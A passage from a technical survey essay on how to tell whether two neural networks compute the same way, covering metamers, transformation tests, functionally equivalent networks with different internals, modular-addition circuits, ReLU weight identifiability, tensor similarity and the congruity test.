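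They also trained each network on metamers made for the others and reported large differences in the results. But accuracy on the original graph stayed between about 71% and 78%, compared with 76% to 78% after ordinary training. The metamers evidently kept much of the information the other networks needed, so this experiment gives little evidence of idiosyncratic invariances.

### Stretching instead of matching

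In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) look for the most extreme change that a network tolerates, whereas a metamer search stops once the activations match. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, moves a picture's representation at one layer as far as possible from that of a reference picture (the stretch), while keeping the response of a single later neuron close to its original value (the squeeze). The neuron is usually an output, such as the one for "cup".

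The search doesn't need gradients, so it could work on biological neurons, whose weights nobody can read. A generator network turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm tries 50 lists at a time, keeps the best and varies them, for up to 500 rounds. However, the method finds invariance only in a loose sense. In one experiment on a robust ResNet-50, the chosen neuron's response fell by 34% on average.

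Tausani and colleagues showed both kinds of picture to six other networks with ordinary training. The table shows how often those networks chose the right category out of 12 (chance is 8%). The layer listed is where activations had to match for metamers, or differ for Stretch-and-Squeeze pictures.

| Network searched | Method | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Metamers | 99.9% | 93.9% | 31.0% |
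| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Stretch-and-Squeeze | 39.7% | 47.6% | 77.9% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Metamers | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Stretch-and-Squeeze | 84.3% | 72.2% | 72.1% |

For the ordinary network, metamers become harder to recognise with depth, while Stretch-and-Squeeze pictures become easier, a trend people also showed with the Stretch-and-Squeeze pictures. These results are consistent because the two methods do opposite things at the chosen layer. A metamer that matches the pixels is nearly a copy of the photograph, whereas stretching the pixels produces a picture as different from the photograph as the search can find.

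Metamers preserve a whole layer of activations, while Stretch-and-Squeeze preserves only one number, so its search has much more freedom. But its generator was trained on natural images, which pulls the search towards natural-looking pictures, much as a preference for smoothness does in other searches.

The 31% figure for the ordinary network's late metamers should be read with caution, because the search seems to have matched the activations poorly. At that layer, the metamers' average distance from the original was 357, hardly less than the 385 between two natural pictures of the same category. The other networks' failure to recognise these metamers is therefore weak evidence about invariances.

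The robust network's metamers, by contrast, matched closely and were almost always recognisable, while its Stretch-and-Squeeze pictures were less so. Someone who used only metamers might conclude that other networks share nearly all of the robust network's invariances, and miss the clear limits that Stretch-and-Squeeze reveals.

### From training methods to transformations

Noise-like pictures can show that two networks differ without showing which attribute is responsible. In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) look for differences that people can name. They compare training methods, not individual networks, by averaging over many training runs. They try to find a distinguishing transformation, a change to the input that considerably alters the predictions of networks trained by one method but not of those trained by the other.

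This definition alone would admit adversarial changes and pathological pictures. Shah and colleagues therefore call a transformation informative only if it involves a feature that occurs naturally in the data and means something to people. Since no formula captures the second condition, they don't search for transformations directly. They look for differences in which training pictures each method relies on:

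1. They train many networks with each method on random subsets of the training data, and use regression to estimate how much each training picture affects the prediction for each test picture.
2. For each test picture, they remove the part of this pattern of influence that the two methods share.
3. They find the main directions in what remains, and collect the test pictures that fit each direction best.
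4. A person, or a model such as CLIP, identifies what the collected pictures have in common.
5. They add that feature to other pictures and measure its effect on both sets of networks.

One comparison was between networks trained with and without data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training pictures. The method identified a group of pictures of spiders on webs. Overlaying a faint web on other pictures raised the average probability of "spider" by 11 percentage points in networks trained with augmentation, but by only 1 point in networks trained without it. Another comparison, on photographs of birds, led to a transformation few people would have listed in advance, adding a yellow square. This raised the probability of "landbird" by 12 points in networks trained from scratch and lowered it in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

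Some of the differences are only of degree, and invariance sets don't capture those. For example, a small black-and-white patch raised the probability of "dog" by 14 percentage points in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one setting of the learning rate and batch size, and by 9 points in networks trained with another.

Step 5 is an ordinary test with a transformation chosen by people, and it has the usual weaknesses. For example, a web drawn across the whole picture also covers the object. ModelDiff adds a way to decide what to test. It cannot explain why two networks trained by the same method share so few invariances, because it averages over those differences. It may also miss features that nobody can recognise in a group of pictures.

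### Are unnatural inputs a fair test?

One might object that the differences measured with STIR and metamers never matter in practice. A hospital's classifier, for example, will never receive a picture of noise that has the same representation as an X-ray. Shah and colleagues accept a similar objection when they exclude pathological inputs.

Golan and colleagues reply that natural inputs are too easy to reveal differences between accurate networks. They imagine a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better cameras. Its answers on ordinary photographs would look like a person's. Searching for images on which two networks disagree is an efficient way to expose such differences in how they classify.

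They tested this on nine networks that recognise handwritten digits by showing 30 people 720 controversial pictures and 100 ordinary ones. The network that best matched people's judgements models how images of each digit are distributed, instead of only learning to separate the digits. It kept its advantage when the search for controversial pictures started from real digits instead of noise, so the result doesn't depend entirely on starting from noise.

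Feather and colleagues add that making metamers look natural would defeat the purpose of the test. Requiring smoothness did make metamers easier to recognise, but the smoothness came from the search rather than the network. Metamers generated without that requirement show the network's own invariances.

These replies establish that unnatural inputs can reveal real differences between networks, but not that those differences predict performance in ordinary use. Feather and colleagues' own results suggest that they often don't. Across 26 image networks, the recognisability of a network's metamers did not correlate significantly with its accuracy on distorted photographs or other unfamiliar kinds of image. Feather and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that metamers measure something other tests miss, but it also means that a hospital could not use metamers to predict how well a classifier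 will work on images from a new scanner.

How much the objection matters therefore depends on the claim. To predict failures on photographs, it is better to test a transformation that could plausibly occur in them, such as a spider web in the background, and to use the search only to suggest candidates. But a single noise image on which two networks give different answers refutes the claim that they compute the same function.

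## Networks that behave alike and compute differently

Two networks could give the same output for every possible picture, including noise, and still compute it in different ways. Their invariance sets would then match for any list of changes to the input. This is the most serious objection to treating shared invariance as evidence about internal mechanisms. Its importance depends on how closely the networks agree. The cases of exact agreement involve very simple networks, while the language models studied so far are only roughly equal in accuracy, which is much weaker support for the objection.

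### A hidden layer that changes while the function stays the same

The simplest exact case is a linear network with two layers. The first layer's weights, W1, turn an input x into the hidden representation W1·x, and the second layer's weights, W2, turn that into the output W2·W1·x. For any invertible matrix M,

W2·W1 = (W2·M⁻¹)·(M·W1)

because M⁻¹ undoes M. One can therefore multiply the first layer's weights by M and the second layer's by M⁻¹. Every hidden representation changes, but no output does.

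Suppose the input consists of two numbers, s (1 for a cow's shape, −1 for a plane's) and b (1 for grass, −1 for sky). Network A copies both into its hidden layer and outputs the first, so its output is s. Network B multiplies A's hidden layer by the matrix M with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), so its hidden neurons compute s + 3b and b. Its output is the first minus three times the second, which is again s.

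| Picture | Hidden layer of A | Hidden layer of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | 1 |
| Cow in the sky | (1, −1) | (−2, −1) | 1 |
| Plane on grass | (−1, 1) | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Plane in the sky | (−1, −1) | (−4, −1) | −1 |

Neither network's output depends on the background. In B's hidden layer, the activation vector for a cow on grass points in almost the same direction as the vector for a plane on grass (the cosine is 0.98) and almost opposite to the vector for a cow in the sky. In A's hidden layer, both cosines are 0. The CKA score between the two layers is 0.71, although the networks compute the same function.

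Activation patching also distinguishes the two networks. If one runs each network on a cow on grass and replaces the value of its first hidden neuron with the value from a cow in the sky, A still outputs 1, but B outputs −2 − 3 = −5, which means "plane". B's first neuron includes the background, which the next layer cancels, and only an intervention between those two steps reveals this.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every pair of weight matrices that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible error on a task. In one task, the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve this task perfectly while the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, form a picture of an elephant in which the hierarchy isn't visible.

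### Decoding, similarity and noise

Braun and colleagues then let the weights of such networks drift randomly among solutions with the same function. A linear decoder trained on the first hidden layer soon stopped working, because its weights stayed fixed while the representation changed. If an invertible matrix M maps the old representation to the new one, a newly trained decoder would still work, because if D decodes the background from the old layer, D·M⁻¹ decodes it from the new one. The experiment therefore shows that a decoder may not transfer between two networks with the same function, but it doesn't show that either network has lost the information.

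They also tried predicting one network's hidden layer from another's by linear regression, a common way of comparing networks with brains. On average, the predictions were only slightly better between networks that computed the same function than between networks that computed different ones. The amount of irrelevant information each layer kept mattered more. A layer that retains nearly everything about the input can predict almost any other layer, regardless of what either network computes.

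Comparing tables of similarities between inputs, as CKA does, was equally unreliable for most solutions. The exceptions were solutions that keep the weights, or the hidden activations and second-layer weights, as small as possible. For these, the training data determine the whole table of similarities. But the two kinds of solution have different tables, so two networks with the same function can still get an imperfect score.

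The error caused by input noise and the performance on new data both depend only on the product W2·W1, so neither constrains the hidden layer. The error caused by weight noise also depends on the individual weight matrices. In the example, noise of a given strength in the second layer's weights adds 5.5 times as much squared error to B as to A, because B's hidden activations are larger. For noise in the first layer's weights, the factor is 10. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions least affected by weight noise are the ones with the smallest hidden activations and second-layer weights, and that these solutions all share one table of similarities.

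The objection should apply less often in practice than in the analysis, which covers all solutions, however unlikely training is to find them. Ordinary training often favours small weights, and when it does, two networks that learn the same function may also end up with similar representations. CKA's success in matching layers across the ten CIFAR-10 networks suggests that the representations of trained networks differ much less than they could.

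Nonlinear networks have this freedom too. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then altered its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training pictures formed an image of two elephants. The predicted label stayed the same for every training picture. They also made changes that preserve the network's function on all inputs, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding neurons whose outgoing weights are zero. These changes were enough to produce a table of similarities unrelated to the task, and they made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

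One could reply that A and B use the same mechanism in different coordinates, since both compute a linear function of s and b, and M only relabels the intermediate results. Whether this is right depends on whether a mechanism includes the roles of individual neurons. Anyone who defines similarity by comparing internals directly has to decide this. Defining it by shared invariance avoids the decision, but only because shared invariance cannot detect differences in those roles.

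### A loop and a chain with the same output

Some systems that behave alike differ by more than a change of coordinates. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two systems with different causal connections. Each has four on/off units, which all update together in discrete steps.

In the first system, each of the four units takes input from the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. The units are noisy and follow this rule with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The second system is a chain. At each step, its first unit is randomly on or off with equal probability, and each later unit correctly copies the one before it with probability 0.697. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 in the first system and from unit 3 in the chain.

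Without noise, the loop returns its input. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 each contain the value of unit 1 mixed with the values of two others. When unit 1 combines them at the next step, each of the other values appears twice and cancels, while its own original value appears three times and survives. To include the noise, replace each probability p by 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect unit and 0 for a coin flip. These numbers multiply along the way:

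0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155

In the chain, the input passes through two copying steps, which gives 0.394² ≈ 0.155. Both outputs therefore match the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 57.8%, whatever the starting state of the other units.

He and his colleagues measure the internal difference with integrated information, a quantity from a disputed theory of consciousness. It is roughly how much of a system's influence over its own past and future states would be lost if the system were cut apart in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the loop and 0 for the chain. Even readers who reject the theory can agree that a system with feedback works differently from one without it.

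Trials with this input and output cannot distinguish the two systems, however many are run, because every possible result has the same probability in both. Recording one suitable unit between the input and output gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. Recording only some of the units can also fail to distinguish systems. In a related network with two unrecorded units, the recordings depended only on the product of those two units' reliabilities until the experimenters intervened on one of them.

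The equality holds only at the chosen delay, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Another two steps later, unit 1 of the loop still matches the original input about 51.2% of the time (0.155² ≈ 0.024), while unit 3 of the chain depends on a later coin flip and matches only half the time. Given enough trials at this longer delay, someone could tell the two networks apart from behaviour alone. But He and colleagues prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a counterpart without feedback that has the same input–output probabilities, so testing at a new delay can rule out one counterpart without ruling out all of them.

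### The clock and the pizza

Trained networks provide a less exact but more natural case. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so one can check every answer, and networks that get them all right give the same answer to every input.

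Earlier work had found that such networks place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and add the angles. Writing w for the angle between neighbouring numbers, a network can do this with the identity

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The score for a candidate answer c is then cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right sum. This "clock" algorithm must multiply quantities that depend on different inputs. A transformer can do this multiplication with attention, which combines information from different tokens using weights that depend on the tokens.

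Zhong and colleagues also trained a version in which the attention weights were constant, so that the network could only add the two representations before its ReLU layer. They described a different procedure there, the "pizza". It takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle, which lies at

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of the midpoint from the centre depends on a + b, though the first factor can be negative and put it on the opposite side. The network removes this ambiguity, and doubles the angle, by combining absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily. It relies on the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The resulting score is

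|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour circle, the right answer would get the following scores.

| Sum | Clock's score | Pizza's score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 8 + 2 = 10 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 8 and 2 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and gives no information about the answer. Networks get around this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right with only one of its circles and 91.4% with three.

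Other algorithms are possible. Zhong and colleagues found signs that some networks combine the two, and only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles.

### Whether the scores separate them

A test that compares only answers cannot separate these networks, because all their answers are correct. Lubana and colleagues' definition cannot separate them either. If the latents are a and b, changing either one changes each network's answer, so both invariance sets are empty and the networks count as similar. The latents could instead be a + b and a − b, which determine a and b because 59 is odd. Both networks' answers then depend on a + b but not on a − b, so the networks again count as similar.

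Average loss does not reveal the pizza algorithm's extra factor, even though loss depends on scores as well as answers. Randomising a − b over the full set of pairs only reshuffles pairs that have the same sum, so the average loss stays the same for any network. Detecting the factor requires comparing scores pair by pair.

Zhong and colleagues did this with a measure they called distance irrelevance. They took the standard deviation of the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, averaged it over all differences, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that a − b accounts for most of the variation, as expected for the pizza algorithm. The value was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

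A second measure compares how the scores respond to small changes in the first number's representation with how they respond to small changes in the second's. If a network only adds the two representations, it should respond to both changes in the same way. The similarity was 99.4% in the constant-attention network and 33.4% in the other. This test requires access to the representations as well as the outputs.

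Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether the networks differ as much as these numbers suggest. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they grouped neurons by the circle they respond to and studied each group together, using two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each type. If the clock account were right, the inputs to the ReLU layer should form a circle. In both networks, the inputs filled a disc, as midpoints do, and neurons were most active when a and b were close together. They conclude that both designs use the same algorithm, and that the clock circuit doesn't arise naturally.

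Measurements on hundreds of newly trained networks mostly support the similarity. Each measurement identified the pair of numbers that activated a neuron most. The distributions of these pairs in the two kinds of transformer were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart on a standard distance measure. Both were 0.17 to 0.21 from the distribution in a simpler network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

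The scores are more mixed. Distance irrelevance overlapped considerably between the two kinds of transformer, and neither of the two measures always distinguished them. But on the second measure, the distance between them was 0.78, not far below the 0.97 between the ordinary transformers and a network that simply adds its inputs. The 0.78 is hard to reconcile with Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' statement that the two kinds of transformer are very close under all metrics. They also report that some neurons in the ordinary transformers respond directly to a + b, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak extra nonlinearity. The first-layer geometry is nearly the same, but the computation still differs somewhat.

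The algorithms can also count as the same if we describe them less finely. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks to a method based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which each remainder narrows down the answer. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, the neurons for each circle similarly favour a set of candidates close to the answer on that circle, and the sets for different circles have little in common besides the answer.

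On this account, clock and pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm, and McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits implementing it can be very different. Two programs can run the same search procedure but store their data differently, and whether they "work in the same way" depends on whether the storage matters. So the objection still applies, although the common algorithm makes this example less dramatic than it looked in 2023.

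Finer outputs do help if they are summarized in the right way. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares artificial tables of scores built from the two algorithms and finds that a set of functions designed for either algorithm accounts for 81% of the variation in the other's scores, so a good overall fit doesn't identify the algorithm. Distance irrelevance is more specific. It was between 0.976 and 0.990 for all of that paper's networks, which were trained on sums modulo 31 with several learning rules, and these values are far into the clock's range. No summary of the scores would distinguish networks A and B in the linear example, because their scores are identical.

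### Equal accuracy and circuits of different sizes

He and colleagues also compared trained networks by the number of components that carry the answer. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a six-digit string of zeros and ones and track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

To find the units that carry this information, they ran a network on the beginnings of two strings, a base and a donor. They replaced the values of some hidden units in the base run with those from the donor run, then let the network read the rest of the string. The swap succeeds if the network gives the answer that the donor's beginning would require. They define the circuit as the smallest set of units for which the swap succeeds more than 90% of the time. The circuit contained two units in 10 of the networks, three in 19 and four in the remaining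 one.

They applied the same method to six language models: GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and five models of the same design that differed from one another only in random seed. Each model had to complete sentences in which one person, whose name appears twice, gives something to another person, whose name appears only once and is the right answer. The components were attention heads, the units that carry out attention in each layer. The table shows how often the best set of each size succeeded, with sets drawn from the 14 most influential heads in each model.

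| Model | Task accuracy | Best one head | Best two heads | Best three heads | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
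| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

GPT-2 small seems to spread the answer over more heads than the others, since its best pair succeeds less than half the time. The evidence for different circuits is weaker among the five seed models. They all need two heads at the 90% threshold, and whether their circuit sizes differ at 95% depends on a few percentage points. Their heads are also in similar layers. Four of the models use one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, and the fifth uses layers 8 and 9. In one seed model, the circuit size at 95% went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed.

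Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition than equal invariance, as McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT showed. The six language models may also respond differently to altered sentences, which He and colleagues didn't test. If the models do, a test of invariance might detect the difference, and they would not be an example of networks that share their invariances but differ internally.

The recurrent networks are a better example because there are only 64 strings of six zeros and ones. Networks that classify all 64 correctly make the same predictions, so their predictions also respond identically to any change that turns one of these strings into another. Their scores may still differ, as they did for modular addition, and they might classify longer strings differently.

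However, two circuits may differ in size only because their networks use different coordinates. In the linear example, swapping the first hidden neuron of A is enough to give the donor's answer. In B, the same swap gives the donor's answer only 75% of the time, averaged over all pairs of pictures, because the second neuron still subtracts the background of the base picture. The circuit therefore has one neuron in A and two in B, even though a single matrix turns one network into the other.

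### When the function determines the weights

The objection can be answered, at least for exact agreement. The linear example works because a linear network's output contains no trace of its individual hidden neurons, but a ReLU neuron can leave a trace because it switches on and off. For example, the function 3·ReLU(x − 2) is flat up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 3. The bend is where the neuron switches on, and the change in slope is the combined effect of its incoming and outgoing weights. The only ambiguity is the familiar rescaling of a ReLU neuron's weights, since ReLU(3x − 6) is the same function.

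Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, extended this idea to many inputs and layers. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. The boundaries between regions are where some neuron switches on or off. A first-layer neuron's boundary is flat, and its orientation and position give the neuron's incoming weights up to a constant. A later neuron's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's, because the later neuron's input changes when the earlier one switches. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons.

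They prove that these boundaries determine the number of neurons in each layer and all the weights, up to renumbering and rescaling neurons. If two networks that satisfy the conditions compute the same function on all inputs, they must therefore be the same network in every respect that matters, and the objection fails for them. The conditions are:

- The network is fully connected, with ReLU neurons.
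- Every boundary leaves a visible change in the output. This fails, for example, if switching off an entire later layer hides what the earlier neurons are doing.
- The boundaries of any two connected neurons cross somewhere.
- The weights don't belong to an exceptional set that has probability zero if one draws them at random from a continuous distribution.

The third condition excludes some networks that random weights can produce. If one neuron is always off when the next is on, a small change in the weight between them has no effect on the output, so the function does not determine that weight. Rolnick and Körding point out that networks with such extra freedom make up a set of positive measure.

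The fourth condition excludes Braun and colleagues' duplicated neurons and neurons with zero outgoing weights, because random weights are almost never exactly equal or exactly zero. But trained weights aren't drawn at random, and training often leaves some neurons with almost no effect. A result about random weights gives little assurance about these neurons.

In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) study architectures in which no layer is wider than the one before it. For each such architecture, they construct a network whose function determines its weights up to renumbering and rescaling of neurons. This shows that no other change of weights preserves the function of every network with that architecture, but it doesn't rule out other changes in a typical trained network. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) finds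 that the freedom to change the weights without changing the function varies from one setting of the weights to another, even within one architecture. Other papers, including *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021), look for conditions that guarantee that a particular network's function determines its weights.

Recovery also works in practice on a small scale. Rolnick and Körding wrote an algorithm that finds the boundaries by choosing inputs and observing the network's outputs. It accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two or more hidden layers, including some trained on MNIST, and most of the second layer in networks with two hidden layers. The later layers in these tests were small, often 10 neurons wide. The method doesn't apply to networks with pooling layers, which many image classifiers use, and adding noise to the outputs makes it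 fail.

### Why a finite list of transformations falls short

These results require the function to be known on all inputs, including ones that could never occur. The two networks that count white pixels, one across the whole picture and one in quarters, compute different functions only on inputs with negative brightness, which no camera produces. On real pictures, the four quarter totals are never negative, so their ReLU neurons never switch off and leave no bend in the output.

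Even with unlimited realistic inputs, a finite number of tests leaves gaps. Three extra neurons can add the term

ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

which is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, returns to 0 at x = 3 and stays there. If no test input lies between 1 and 3, the enlarged network gives the same output on every test as the original. For pictures, x could be a weighted sum of the pixels. Any finite set of pictures leaves gaps between the values of this sum, and one can move and narrow the bump to fit into one of them.

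Rolnick and Körding's algorithm gets around this by choosing each new input based on earlier outputs, until it has located every bend it can find. They expect the number of queries for the first layer to grow only slightly faster than the number of weights when all layers have the same width. Even at that rate, a large network with millions of weights or more would need many queries. The algorithm also needs outputs precise enough to measure slopes, whereas an invariance test often records only labels or an average loss.

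An invariance set contains even less information, because it omits how the network responds to the changes that do affect it. The majority-vote networks f and h have the same invariance set although they compute different functions. Results that assume two networks compute the same function cannot apply to networks like these.

The proofs also assume that the two functions are exactly equal, so they don't imply that networks with nearly equal functions have similar weights. But if two networks satisfy the conditions and differ internally by more than renumbering and rescaling, their outputs must differ on some input. A search could in principle find that input, though it may look nothing like a photograph.

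## Definitions based on the internals, and whether they do better

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) introduced tensor similarity, which is calculated from the weights. For one family of networks, it compares two functions on all inputs at once, which removes the need to search for an input on which they differ. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to compare the algorithms that two networks carry out without first working out what those algorithms are. Either could replace shared invariance if invariance is too coarse. But both raise the same questions as invariance about what the test requires, which differences it misses, and how far the verdict depends on the analyst's choices.

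### Tensor similarity

The family consists of networks that multiply where others use ReLU. In a bilinear layer, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together. The layer's outputs are then polynomials of degree two, and further layers raise the degree. For one output of one layer,

output = Σ A_jk · x_j · x_k, with A_jk = Σ_h D_h · L_hj · R_hk

where L_hj and R_hk are the weights in neuron h's two sums and D_h is the neuron's weight in the output. The numbers A_jk form a table that contains everything about the function. (With several outputs or layers the table has more than two dimensions, which makes it a tensor.)

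Different tables can still give the same function. A_jk and A_kj are both coefficients of x_j · x_k, so the output depends only on their average. If we replace both entries with that average, two layers have the same table exactly when they compute the same polynomial. For example, one network might compute xy with a single neuron that multiplies x by y. Another might square x + y in one neuron and x − y in a second, then output (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, which also equals xy. After averaging, both tables have 1/2 in the two entries for the product xy and 0 elsewhere.

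Tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such tables, with the entries weighted so that for a single layer it equals

E[f(x) · g(x)] / √(E[f(x)²] · E[g(x)²])

Here f and g are the two networks' outputs, and E is the average over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The weights determine this average exactly, so the calculation needs no data. The score is 1 if one function is a positive multiple of the other, and −1 if it is a negative multiple.

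This solves one of the problems with invariance sets. For the patches of red and green light, the scores z_1 + z_2 and z_1 − z_2 have a similarity of 0. Describing the patches by brightness and tint doesn't change the similarity, because rotating the axes leaves the normal distribution unchanged. But the units of the inputs do matter. If s is shape and b is background, a network that outputs s + b has a similarity of 0.71 to one that outputs s. Recording the background on a scale that makes its values ten times as large reduces its weight in an equivalent network to 0.1. Treating the rescaled inputs as standard normal then raises the similarity to 0.995.

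The two networks that compute xy also have a similarity of 1, although one has twice as many neurons and calculates squares along the way. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that the measure can verify whether two subnetworks have the same internal logic, but their definition of equivalence requires only that the functions be proportional. Tensor similarity therefore removes the gaps left by a finite list of test inputs, but it does not resolve the objection that networks with the same function can compute it differently.

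With more layers, the measure responds to some internal differences, but only as a side effect of how it is calculated. Averaging over every ordering of the inputs would require writing out the whole tensor, which is far too large, so the method averages within each layer and passes the result to the next. Suppose one network computes x_1x_2 and x_3x_4 and then multiplies them, while another does the same with x_1x_3 and x_2x_4. Both compute x_1x_2x_3x_4, but their first layers have no product in common, so the layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0.

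### What the experiments with tensor similarity show

The clearest experiment used a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave when it receives a particular signal. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer network on photographs of house numbers, then stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training pictures and labelled those pictures "9". The network learned to answer "9" for 96% of stamped pictures and classified 81% of clean test pictures correctly. The researchers saved copies of the network throughout training and compared them in pairs. The table shows the average similarity between copies that were both saved before the backdoor was introduced or both saved after, minus the average similarity between copies saved one before and one after.

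| What the comparison uses | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean pictures | 0.09 |
| Outputs on stamped pictures | 0.62 |
| Weights, compared directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs on stamped pictures detects the backdoor best, but only someone who already knows about the stamp can do it. Tensor similarity works without that knowledge, and computing it for one output at a time shows which answer the backdoor affects. However, it requires an earlier copy of the network without the backdoor. The experiment also doesn't establish how much the score must change to be suspicious, and ordinary further training can change it too.

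Most of these comparisons are between copies from a single training run, which is easier than comparing independently trained networks. In one test across runs, the researchers calculated how learning the digit 9 had changed one network's tensor. A second network, trained from another seed, became more similar to that change when it learned 9, less similar when further training made it forget 9, and more similar again when it relearned the digit.

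Standard normal inputs look like noise, so tensor similarity can register differences that never affect the network in use. To test how much this matters, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, using nine different distributions of inputs. For eight of them, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of the networks' outputs on inputs from the distribution they were trained on. The correlation was 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. That number was almost never the second-highest, so many weights had no effect on the answers but still counted in the comparison. Many combinations of pixel values don't occur in photographs, so the two measures might also disagree about image classifiers.

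The method's main limitation is that it does not cover ReLU networks or standard transformers, which excludes nearly every network that researchers have tested for shared invariances. It does cover transformers whose attention has been rebuilt from multiplications, and the largest model in the paper is a two-layer language model of this kind with 2.9 million parameters.

### Interpretive equivalence

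Sun and Toneva's proposal applies to standard networks and is about algorithms. They define an interpretation as a simplified causal model of a network, such as a short program. Each step corresponds to a group of the network's components, and changing the step has the same effect as changing those components. An implementation is any network that the interpretation describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

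Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva sample them with a test they call congruity:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Since the changes should leave the algorithm alone, each variant counts as another implementation.
2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Measure the distance between two variants by how badly the best linear maps convert their representations into each other. Score 1 if the two variants of the first network are at least as close to each other as one of them is to the second network's variant, and 0 otherwise.
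3. Do the same with the networks' roles swapped, and add the two scores.
4. Repeat many times and average the sums. Congruity is 1 − |average − 1|.

If the two sets of variants are thoroughly mixed, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so the average and the congruity are both about 1. If every variant is closer to its own set, the average is 2 and the congruity is 0.

In principle, congruity can also be 1 when the two networks' variants are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first network's variants are almost identical, while the second's lie around them at a distance of 1, in directions at right angles to one another. Two variants of the second network are then √2 apart, farther than either is from the first network's variants. The comparisons always score 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, which gives a congruity of 1. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal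 the problem.

### Evidence for the congruity test

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four based on sorting the list and two on looking for duplicates, and translated each into a transformer. For each program, they then trained 100 networks of various sizes to follow its internal steps. All 600 networks were right at least 96% of the time.

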